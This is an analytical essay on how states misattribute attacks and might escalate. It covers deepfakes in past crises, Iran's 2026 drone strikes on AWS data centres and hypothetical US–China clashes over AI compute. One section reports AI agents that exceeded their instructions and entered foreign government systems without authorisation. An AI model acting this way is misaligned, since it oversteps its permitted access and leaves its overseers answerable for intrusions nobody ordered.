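Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's air traffic control, and investigators find code that a rival's hackers have used before. They judge that they would be three times as likely to find this code if the rival were guilty than if someone else were. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to triple the odds that the rival is guilty.

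In calm times, officials might have put the chance that the rival was responsible at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The code triples those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. During a crisis, officials might have started at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and the same code would triple those to 9 to 2, or about 82%.

If the government retaliates once it is 75% sure the suspect is guilty, it will retaliate in the crisis but keep investigating in calm times. To push officials past that threshold in calm times, a forger would need evidence 27 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if it is innocent, compared with only twice as likely in the crisis.

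Suppose investigators trace a payment to a third country two days later, and this finding is four times as likely if the rival is innocent as if it is guilty. The crisis estimate then falls from 82% to 53%, well below the level needed for retaliation. The government would not attack at that point, unless it had felt it had to act on the first night and had already done so.

Officials can reasonably start with more suspicion of a rival during a crisis, because rivals are more likely to attack each other then. But they go wrong if they count the same evidence twice. Suppose they think a rival is 60% likely to be guilty, then receive two copies of one forged recording. If they treat the copies as independent clues, each three times as likely to appear if the rival is guilty as if it is innocent, their estimate rises to 93%. AI makes this error easier to provoke, since one person can now fabricate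 dozens of seemingly independent witness accounts in several languages.

Easy forgery also makes evidence less persuasive. Once officials know that anyone can fake a recording, they may judge an incriminating one to be only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the accused government is guilty as if it is innocent. Such a recording would raise their estimate of guilt from 60% to just 69%. A guilty government benefits from the same doubt, because it can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Whether AI helps the plotter therefore depends on how quickly officials learn to distrust such evidence.

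### Faked media from 2016 to 2022

The case Johnson uses most did not involve AI. In December 2016 a website called AWD News invented a threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. According to IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel*, the story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May. On 23 December Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The next day Israel's defence ministry publicly told him the story was entirely false, according to The Daily Star's *Duped by fake news, Pakistan minister makes nuke threat to Israel*.

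Pakistan is not known to have moved any forces. But the fake fooled Asif, the defence minister of a nuclear power, who had not made a check that would have taken minutes. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* quotes Ali Sarwar Naqvi, a former Pakistani diplomat, as saying that Asif should have consulted the foreign ministry. The episode supports Johnson's claim that leaders believe the worst, even outside a crisis, but it is poor evidence that this leads to military action, since Asif had a day to learn the truth and no Israeli attack to fear in the meantime.

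A less famous case in 2017 came closer to a catalytic plot. People in South Korea received fake phone and social media alerts ordering American military personnel to evacuate the peninsula. North Korea might have taken a real evacuation as a sign that the United States was about to attack. The American military told its personnel that the alerts were fake, and nobody has shown that North Korea reacted to them.

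In March 2022 someone circulated a deepfake, a realistic AI forgery, of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. His office disowned it immediately, and Ukrainian troops fought on. Brookings (2023) calls it the first high-profile deepfake in an armed conflict and notes that Ukrainian officials had warned before the war that Russia might try this. The warning probably helped more than any detection software, because people had heard about the trick before they saw it.

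That October Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Russia's defence minister telephoned several NATO counterparts to tell them so. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, summarises an argument by Polina Sinovets that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare an excuse for using a nuclear weapon to protect 20,000 to 30,000 troops withdrawing across the Dnipro River. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim within a day or so. Ukraine invited international nuclear inspectors, who reported in early November that they had found no sign of work on such a bomb. The false claim occupied several governments for days, but a great power made it in its own name, so there was no third party to expose.

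### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Far more faked material circulated in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. An altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Several Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked Karachi or that troops had entered Islamabad. People on both sides mistook video-game footage for real combat. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, notes that early claims about destroyed Pakistani cities and captured soldiers were quickly discredited.

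Pakistani commanders could see that Karachi was not burning, so false reports about their own country could hardly mislead them. The greater danger was that Indian viewers, believing victory was near, would punish their government for accepting a ceasefire. The Indian government still accepted one on 10 May. A few days later, after the fighting had ended, a forged British newspaper page misled Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who quoted its praise for Pakistan's air force to the Senate.

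The intelligence that made Washington change its mind on 9 May remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable it was. A forgery that reached an intelligence agency would do more damage than one shown on television, and the public would be unlikely to hear about it for years.

India and Pakistan are poorly prepared for such a forgery. According to Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), neither has a system for sharing suspected AI content or checking doubtful reports with the other. Pakistan's official crisis communication procedures do not cover deepfakes. A future mediator may also be slower or less trusted than the Americans were in 2008.

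Drones had a clearer effect on what the two armies did. India attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harops, which can circle over an area and home in on radars. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places on the night of 8 May. After the first night's air battle, drones let both governments keep attacking without risking pilots. This may have delayed the use of heavier weapons, but each wave also gave the other side a reason to strike back. Commanders decided when to launch the drones and where to send them, so the drones' autonomy mattered much less than their price and lack of a crew.

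### The Iran wars of 2025 and 2026

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated clips of ruined Israeli streets and downed F-35 fighters spread widely. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular fakes drew more than 100 million views. Israel knew how many aircraft it had lost. Iranian leaders may have wanted their public to believe the clips, but nobody has shown that they influenced a military order.

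When Israel bombed the gate of Evin prison in Tehran, a video that appeared to show the explosion reached news outlets, and Israel's foreign minister reposted it. Analysts later concluded that it was probably AI-generated. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked it to a network of fake accounts that urged Iranians to revolt, and judged that an Israeli agency or its contractor most likely ran the network. The video was propaganda for an attack that Israel had already decided to carry out.

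That month newspapers reported that cargo aircraft from China had vanished from tracking screens near Iran, which suggested that Beijing might be sending weapons. Of the false reports, this one came closest to causing a US–China quarrel, and it involved no forgery. The airline, Cargolux of Luxembourg, said its flights had not used Iranian airspace, and Washington did not act on the story. If American pilots had been dying over Iran at the time, officials would have been much more suspicious of China from the start and might have given the airline's denial less weight.

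Faked media spread again in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to and shared AI-generated images. The commentary gives no example of a leader who changed a military decision as a result. AI did shape the fighting. American forces used it to help find and strike more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Iran used it to track ships and helicopters. Iran also struck American data centres during the war.

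No fake in these cases demonstrably changed what an army did, though several deceived ministers and very large audiences. It is reasonable to conclude that armed forces still rely mainly on their own sensors, which a cheap fake does not reach. It is also reasonable to conclude that no capable forger has yet released a fake when leaders had only minutes to decide, so Johnson's full scenario remains untested. Herb Lin, whose essay Drollette introduces, lists overloaded analysts among the dangers of AI, alongside amplified disinformation and shorter decision times. An overloaded analyst's error might be harder to trace than a single fake, because it would look like an ordinary mistake.

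### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked air bases in Russia with small drones it had smuggled into the country. Its agents had hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One target, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and had taken eighteen months to prepare.

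Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the number was closer to 20, of which about ten were destroyed. Some were Tu-95 bombers, which Russia no longer builds. These bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces and had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. A client of the United States had therefore destroyed part of the nuclear forces of Russia, the main nuclear rival of the United States.

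The drones did little on their own. People chose the bases, the aircraft and the hour, and pilots in Ukraine steered the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. The security service said that some drones lost their signal, switched to AI software that followed a planned route, and detonated automatically at the target. Its engineers had reportedly trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. Autonomy let some drones hit targets they would otherwise have missed, but commanders could not call those drones back.

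The White House said that Ukraine had not told President Trump about the attack in advance. Keith Kellogg, the president's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking a country's nuclear forces raises the risk because nobody knows what the other side will do. American officials had told Kyiv of their concern a year earlier, after Ukrainian drones struck radars that warn Russia of nuclear missiles, but this did not stop Ukraine from planning the attack on the bombers. Ukraine wanted to reduce the bombardment of its cities, which did not require pulling the United States into the war.

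On paper, Moscow had grounds to hold Washington responsible. The nuclear doctrine Putin approved in November 2024 treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Its conditions for nuclear use also include attacks on important military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Russia invoked neither provision, and its negotiators met the Ukrainians in Istanbul as planned the day after the Ukrainian operation. On 4 June Putin told Trump that he would have to respond, and two days later Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukrainian cities. That was one of the largest attacks of the war, but Russia had launched even more drones the night before the operation, so it is hard to say how much of the June bombardment was retaliation.

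The chain of catalytic escalation therefore stopped at the third link, because Russia responded against Ukraine, the client, and not against the United States, its patron. The attack left most of Russia's nuclear forces untouched, including its submarines and land-based missiles, so Moscow did not need to act at once. It also had reason to believe the American denial, because Trump was trying to broker a peace and had quarrelled publicly with Zelensky in February. The Russian ambassador in London told Sky News that only Britain and the United States had the satellite data for such an attack, but he accepted Trump's denial and complained that London had issued none. In the terms of the earlier example, the evidence suggested American involvement, but Russia's starting suspicion was low.

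China would be more vulnerable than Russia in a similar case, because it has far fewer nuclear weapons and many of its missiles travel on lorries that small drones could reach. If Taiwan destroyed a dozen launchers carrying conventional missiles during a blockade, and some of those launchers could also carry nuclear missiles, Beijing would strongly suspect American help from the start, since Washington sells Taiwan drones and shares intelligence with it. Beijing might not believe an American president who truthfully denied knowing about the attack in advance.

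### AI agents in foreign systems

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered foreign computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal. No government concerned is known to have responded with force or treated an intrusion as an act of war. This is unsurprising for Australia, which is a close ally of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and had little reason to suspect an American attack.

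Johnson's argument involves a plotter, but these intrusions don't require one. An agent that exceeds its instructions can leave evidence that looks like a hostile operation even though nobody ordered one, as in RAND's Los Angeles exercise. In a false-flag attack, an innocent government can clear itself by exposing the real culprit. If an American company's agent broke into the network of a Chinese port, the evidence would correctly point to that company. Washington would have to prove that no official had asked for the intrusion, which is much harder than proving that someone else did it. The company's own records would be the best evidence, and Beijing would have to decide whether to trust them.

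## Iran's 2026 strikes on American data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran was firing back at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American bases. Responsibility was clear, because Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs most of Iran's missiles and drones, had launched the attacks. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

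### What the drones hit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out storage and computing power. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones that have their own power and cooling. The zones of a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Customers who keep copies in several zones should not notice if one fails.

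AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. The table shows the situation as AWS reported it in its updates of 15 September, which Markovic (2026) summarises in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

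| AWS region | 1 March | Afterwards | Mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Two of three zones went offline | AWS was still repairing shared equipment and two zones | Data held only in the remaining zone is lost for good |
| Bahrain | One zone went offline | A second zone failed in April, which took down the whole region | All data held only in this region is lost for good |

Two of the three AWS zones in the UAE failed on the same day, and AWS had not designed the region to survive that. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, at least two would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. That calculation works for floods and faulty generators but not for an attacker, who can pick several targets at once, and buildings this large are hard to hide.

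The outages affected the ride-hailing firm Careem, several payment companies and three of the largest Emirati banks. AP called the disruption "localized and limited" compared with software failures that have taken down AWS services worldwide. By September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, AWS had restored five services at its Abu Dhabi facility and five in Bahrain, with more than 130 still disrupted at each.

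Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that most customers had moved out before the losses became permanent. Those who lost data had kept it in only one place. Local law may partly explain this, since the UAE generally requires domestic companies to keep certain data in the country. The government has since let some organisations move their data abroad.

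Iran's claims go further than the confirmed damage. The Guards say they aimed at the Bahrain site, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published in March, found it unclear whether the drone missed the building or was meant for something else nearby. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) also covers the Guards' claim to have attacked an AWS building in Bahrain and a Bahraini ministry's report of a fire at a company. AWS's account of damage in several Bahraini zones makes that claim credible. An alleged attack on Microsoft sites remains only a claim until Microsoft or a Gulf government provides similar support.

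### The war up to December 2026

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping on 2 March. Iran and the United States agreed a truce on 8 April and held talks in Islamabad, but on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reports that an interim agreement took effect on 18 June and that Washington lifted the blockade. Fighting resumed in July. The agreement had allowed sixty days to reach a full settlement, but the two countries did not reach one in that time, according to The National's *Iran attacks Bahrain in 'blatant challenge' to peace push* (2026).

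Iran attacked Bahrain several times in mid-November, and on 18 November it attacked Kuwait for the first time since September. It said it was aiming at American radars and at drone and missile installations. The most recent data-centre damage that AWS has described dates from April, but the war was still going on in early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that the reinstated blockade had turned away 163 vessels. Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, and President Trump said that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

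### Iran's reasons and Amazon's answer

The Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim. It told customers to move their data elsewhere, suspended some charges and promised to stay in both countries. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told a defence news site that sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United States, though some contractors' data may have been affected.

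Iran also had reasons to attack that did not depend on what was on the servers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that such strikes hurt America's Gulf allies, used up scarce air-defence missiles and imposed economic costs on Iran's enemies. The threats that followed also suggest broader aims. In March the Guards declared that sites linked to eighteen American technology companies were legitimate targets. The Wall Street Journal lists Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia among the firms they accused of helping the attack on Iran. An internet analyst quoted by the Journal compared data centres to the tankers in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off."

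### When a data centre is a lawful target

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on targets, but customary law binds them to similar rules. According to Just Security's analysis, an attacker may strike a building only if it is a military objective. This means that the building, by its nature, location, purpose or use, makes an effective contribution to military action, and that destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building that fails either condition is civilian.

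Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on what the armed forces do with it now or plan to do with it. Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but that contract does not make every Amazon building a lawful target. A data centre that processes drone video for American targeting would qualify, but one that holds personnel files on the Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers would not. Another Just Security article adds that the attacker has to assess each object separately, so the military use of one bridge does not make another bridge a target. A list of eighteen companies cannot meet that standard because it names companies rather than individual sites.

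An attacker in doubt about whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television said the aim of the strikes was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activity, but Iran had to establish that role before striking. Iran has also made a better argument, summarised by Lawfare, an American site on national security law, that the US military was using the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

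No public evidence shows that the American military used the data centres Iran struck. American rules require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases unless an official authorises an exception. But armed forces prefer to run AI systems close to the fighting because distance adds delay, so some military use of a Gulf site is plausible. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to acquire one. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds that the public record does not settle the sites' status. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the attacks likely war crimes. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, wants governments to treat data centres as entirely off limits, and asks operators to take precautions so that their sites do not become lawful targets.

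The US reading of the law of war would give Iran more freedom to bomb a shared data centre than the reading of the International Committee of the Red Cross would. Just Security describes both views. If Iran could prove that the US military rented a tenth of the servers in one building, the United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective, and the attacker would not have to count the civilian servers inside it when judging whether the harm would be excessive. The Red Cross holds that the attacker must count them, and must consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

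*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines whether governments and companies should physically separate military from civilian data centres. Separation would protect the data centres that banks and hospitals use, but it would also show an enemy which buildings to hit.

American and Israeli forces have attacked data centres too. Lawfare cites reports that they bombed at least two on 5 March. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Guards and the regular army. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says that the strike disrupted soldiers' pay and, according to one newspaper, took the bank's online services offline. Soldiers' pay is more closely tied to military action than park rangers' files are, but lawyers could still dispute whether delaying it gives a definite military advantage.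 These attacks make it harder for Washington to argue that attacking data centres is especially outrageous.

### Washington's response and its promises

American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon's sites, so it is difficult to identify a response to that attack in particular. Officials also had more urgent problems than a cloud outage. On the same day, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. An army report quoted in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) describes the Iranian attacks at the start of the war as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War.

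When the United States linked its strikes to particular Iranian attacks, it cited harm to its forces. After Iran killed American troops in Jordan in July, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said its next air strikes were meant to "swiftly punish" the Guards' units responsible, according to Al-Monitor's *US launches strikes to 'punish' Iran after troops killed* (2026). On 17 November American jets fired on a missile site on Qeshm Island, and an official quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Gulf tensions escalate after US strikes Iranian island* (2026) called this a response to attacks on American personnel and assets. Neither explanation mentioned data centres, although "assets" could be stretched to cover them.

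The bombing of Iranian data centres within days of the attack on Amazon could have been retaliation in kind, but it could also have been an ordinary wartime decision to disrupt Iran's military administration. CSIS's article calls for a new US policy to deter attacks on data as well as on people, which implies that the existing policy did not do so.

Washington has no treaty with any Gulf state that commits it to fight as NATO's does. Its commitments vary by country:

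- Bahrain hosts the US Fifth Fleet. Under an agreement signed in September 2023, the two governments must meet at once at the most senior level if either faces outside aggression, and decide together how to respond.
- The UAE has been a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024, a title that promises closer military cooperation but no defence. American troops are based at Al Dhafra, near Abu Dhabi.
- Qatar has a stronger promise, though only in an executive order, which a later president could cancel. Trump signed it in October 2025 after Israel bombed Doha. It treats any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security.

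The wording of the American commitment to Qatar could cover an attack on a data centre, but Iran hit Amazon's buildings in Bahrain and the UAE. In any case, the United States was already helping to defend its Gulf partners. In November, Central Command said it had intercepted two drones that Iran had launched at Bahrain, where the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed an American radar.

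The Gulf governments have reason to fear entrapment, as the NATO allies did in 1973. They did not start the war, and Iran attacked them largely because they host American forces. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, far more than at Israel. Gulf defence ministers have since approved a joint command centre in Kuwait, which would make their states a little less dependent on Washington.

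An attack in September 2019 is a better guide to how the United States responds when it is not already fighting. Drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly stopped about half of the kingdom's production. Washington blamed Iran and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but did not bomb Iran. The attack did far more damage to the world economy than the strikes on Amazon's data centres. But the plant belonged to Saudi Arabia, and a president might have found it harder to leave an attack on an American company's property unanswered.

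### China's conduct

China has publicly called for the fighting to stop. *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi met a senior Iranian security official in Beijing on 2 November, then urged all sides to seek a political solution rather than resort to arms again. He also met Saudi Arabia's national security adviser and spoke of protecting energy supplies and shipping lanes. The sultan of Oman, which lies across the strait from Iran, was visiting China that week. China is a major customer for Gulf energy, so it has an interest in the survival of states on both sides of the war (*Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026).

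Statements like these do not rule out quieter help for Iran, which Washington had been alleging since before the war. In April 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on companies in China for supplying Iran with an ingredient of missile fuel. That month the State Department also said that a Chinese satellite company was supporting attacks on American interests by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen. The Treasury has also sanctioned several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. If American officials found that a Chinese satellite had guided a drone that destroyed an American data centre, they would have a much more serious grievance than a shipment of chemicals.

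Trump has sometimes described China as benefiting from American efforts. In April he called clearing the Strait of Hormuz "a favor" to China, Japan and France, according to Gulf News' *US-Iran ceasefire*. In December he pressed the Senate for a larger defence budget by citing Chinese military spending, which he put at more than $4 trillion, many times higher than independent estimates. He did not accuse China of joining the war in either remark.

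Both governments also risked losing a trade truce if they quarrelled over Iran. At the end of October 2025, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to pause their trade war for a year. Under the truce, China suspended its newest limits on exports of rare metals and the United States lowered some tariffs.

The Amazon strikes gave Beijing little reason to get involved. The buildings were American, and the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The strikes damaged a rival's project without harming China. A drone hitting one of the data centres that the Chinese company Alibaba runs in Dubai would have given Beijing more reason to get involved, but its complaint would have been against Tehran.

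The blockade brings the United States and China much closer to confrontation. China bought most of Iran's oil exports before the war, so American warships have been turning back cargoes that Chinese refineries wanted. A captain who refused to turn back, or a Chinese naval escort, could start a confrontation, which the loss of some cloud servers did not. A regional war can affect several Chinese interests at once, and compute may not be the most sensitive of them.

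### The Abu Dhabi campus

The strikes matter more because of what American companies plan to build in the Gulf than because of what Iran destroyed there. In May 2025 Trump joined Emirati leaders as they announced a single data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover about 26 square kilometres and draw 5 gigawatts, more than the output of two Hoover Dams. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity.

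The complex is within about 200 miles of Iran. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of servers and buildings at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, which would make the whole five-gigawatt complex worth at least $250 billion. Reuters puts the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, at $30 billion, so the two estimates probably do not cover the same things. Either figure is far above the value of the cloud sites that Iran hit.

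In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate UAE data-centre campus, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra, an air base that Iran has also attacked. A drone aimed at the base could hit the campus by accident, so Iran could also strike the campus deliberately and call it an accident.

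Six people told Reuters in September that Emirati officials were revising the plan for a US-backed AI campus. The later phases will probably become a network of smaller sites across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists the protections officials are considering, including interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and, for military and other very sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented the same news as proof that American air defences cannot protect the Gulf. Its headline exaggerates, since G42 says work is going as planned and nobody has cancelled the project.

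If the UAE spreads its chips across many smaller sites, they will be harder to cripple but perhaps less useful for the largest training runs. Training a very large model works best when its chips sit close together, because they constantly exchange results. Smaller sites work well for answering users' requests, and an attacker would need many more drones to stop them all.

OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September, according to The Wall Street Journal, although the company told Reuters that it was making "good progress". The war may not be the only reason for the delay. Meanwhile, Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and both Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Gulf money and customers attract these firms, and better defences for a half-built project may cost less than starting again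 elsewhere. So far companies have adjusted their plans without leaving the region, and the number of American data centres within range of Iran is likely to grow.

### One strike in a war already under way

The United States and China did not fight over the Amazon strikes. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that other strikes on compute would not lead them to fight.

The case cannot test the second link of the chain, because the United States was already at war with Iran before the first drone reached an Amazon data centre. The strikes could only have affected how hard the United States fought, and it was already fighting hard. The case is also a poor test of the third link, because China had no treaty duty to defend Iran and no property in the buildings.

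The targets were also less valuable than those that most worry strategists. They were cloud facilities that served banks and delivery apps, and AWS could move most of the work to other countries. A campus holding a large share of a leading developer's chips would take much longer to replace, and officials in Washington might see its loss as a defeat in their competition with China.

One case is weak evidence of how likely a strike on a great power's compute is to start a US–China confrontation. If every such strike had the same chance of starting one, a single strike without a confrontation would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any chance up to 95%. The three damaged sites count as one case because they were part of the same war. Lowering the upper limit from 95% to 10% would take 29 separate cases without a confrontation, and those cases would have to resemble the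 one being assessed.

The strikes are better evidence about the first link. Before March 2026, an attack on a large commercial data centre was hypothetical. Iran has now shown that cheap drones can put a cloud region out of service for more than six months. Other governments may find such targets tempting if they conclude that the United States retaliates when its soldiers are killed but not when its servers are destroyed.

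## Scenarios of a US–China confrontation over attacks on compute

Iran attacked American data centres in a war that had already begun. A great power might instead attack a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling too far ahead in AI. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers could deter each other by threatening such attacks.

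### Deterrence by sabotage

The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. The first state to build it might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival that saw such a project nearing success would have strong reasons to wreck it. If every government expects this, none gains by racing ahead.

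A rival would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its software or hardware. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They deny that they are advocating attacks and compare themselves to the analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war.

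The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that neither side could reliably tell how close the other was to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Also in 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that a coalition of middle powers deter both superpowers from building superintelligence, starting with trade restrictions. Such a coalition would act openly, so neither superpower would mistake its measures for the other's.

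A third party that acts secretly is a bigger problem for MAIM. A ballistic missile's track leads back to its launch site, but the early steps of the MAIM ladder work only if the saboteur stays hidden. If China had adopted the policy, Americans would expect it to deny any sabotage, so they would have little reason to believe a truthful denial. Deterrence also depends on states being safe from attack if they hold back. If a government slowed its AI project, lost a data centre to sabotage anyway and wrongly blamed its rival, it would conclude that holding back had not protected it.

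MAIM also gives third parties a better reason to provoke a US–China conflict. The nuclear war that Kahn's ambitious nation hoped to provoke would have ruined that nation too. A third party that tricked the United States and China into wrecking each other's data centres would lose much less, provided that the fighting stopped there. A smaller state might want this if it feared living under whichever power won the AI race, and so might a group that expected superintelligence to kill everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a proposal that someone, perhaps a non-state actor, use advanced AI to do something like "melting all GPUs", the chips that train AI, before anyone loses control of the technology.

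### A client with Chinese weapons hits an American data centre

American cloud companies run large data centres around Mumbai and Hyderabad. Suppose that India and Pakistan go to war again and the Indian army analyses its drone video on rented servers in one of those buildings. Pakistan hits the building with Chinese-made missiles, and four American engineers die in the fire.

The United States has no treaty duty to defend India. During the Gulf strikes it retaliated for the deaths of soldiers, but no one has shown that it retaliated for lost servers. The deaths of four Americans would still make it hard for a president to do nothing. He could impose sanctions on Pakistan and give India the locations of Pakistani launchers. That help would make the United States a participant on India's side, which is the second link.

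China might then fly in replacement missiles or send Pakistan more satellite images, partly because a defeat would embarrass China as the maker of Pakistan's weapons. It might also urge both sides to stop, as it has in every recent crisis, in which case the escalation would probably end there.

The fourth link would depend on what American investigators thought China had contributed to the strike. They would find Chinese parts in the wreckage and would probably learn that Chinese satellites had photographed the building that week, because satellites regularly photograph most large sites. Neither finding would show that a Chinese officer had chosen the target. In 2025, Washington did not act on an Indian general's claim that China had guided Pakistan's forces, but no American had died in that war. After American deaths, and with Congress demanding answers, similar evidence might be enough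 for Washington to threaten China.

The number of such targets may stop growing. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, he will reverse the policy behind the Abu Dhabi campus, though the existing sites will remain. On 15 November the State Department had announced a declaration with nine partners, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, on protecting the supply chains and computer networks that AI depends on. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the partners will act together against economic coercion, theft and smuggling, but the declaration does not commit them to defend anyone's servers.

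### Nobody can agree who did the damage

An American developer is three weeks from finishing its largest model when the cooling fails at its main site and thousands of chips overheat. Investigators find that the control software was altered. A Chinese agency could have done it, but so could a smaller state, an angry employee, a group that wants to stop AI, or an engineer who installed a bad update.

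How strongly officials suspect China after a failure depends on how likely they thought each cause was beforehand. Suppose that in any year ordinary faults have a 10% chance of crippling the site, third-party saboteurs 1% and China 1%. If the site is crippled, the chance that China was responsible is 1 in 12, or about 8%. If both governments have adopted MAIM and the race is close, officials might raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a Chinese attack to 10%. The chance that China was responsible would then be 10 in 21, or about 48%, before anyone had examined the evidence. That suspicion could help a third-party saboteur escape blame.

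This chain is shorter than the others because the victim suspects its rival from the start, without a regional war or a client in between. Whether it ends in a confrontation depends largely on whether the victim can safely wait, as with Schelling's unexplained explosion. A burnt-out data centre will be in the same state next month, which is a reason to wait. But MAIM matters most in a close race, and the United States would lose ground each week it spent investigating, because Chinese training would continue while its own was stopped. Officials who believed that the winner would dominate the world might sabotage a Chinese site just to restore the balance.

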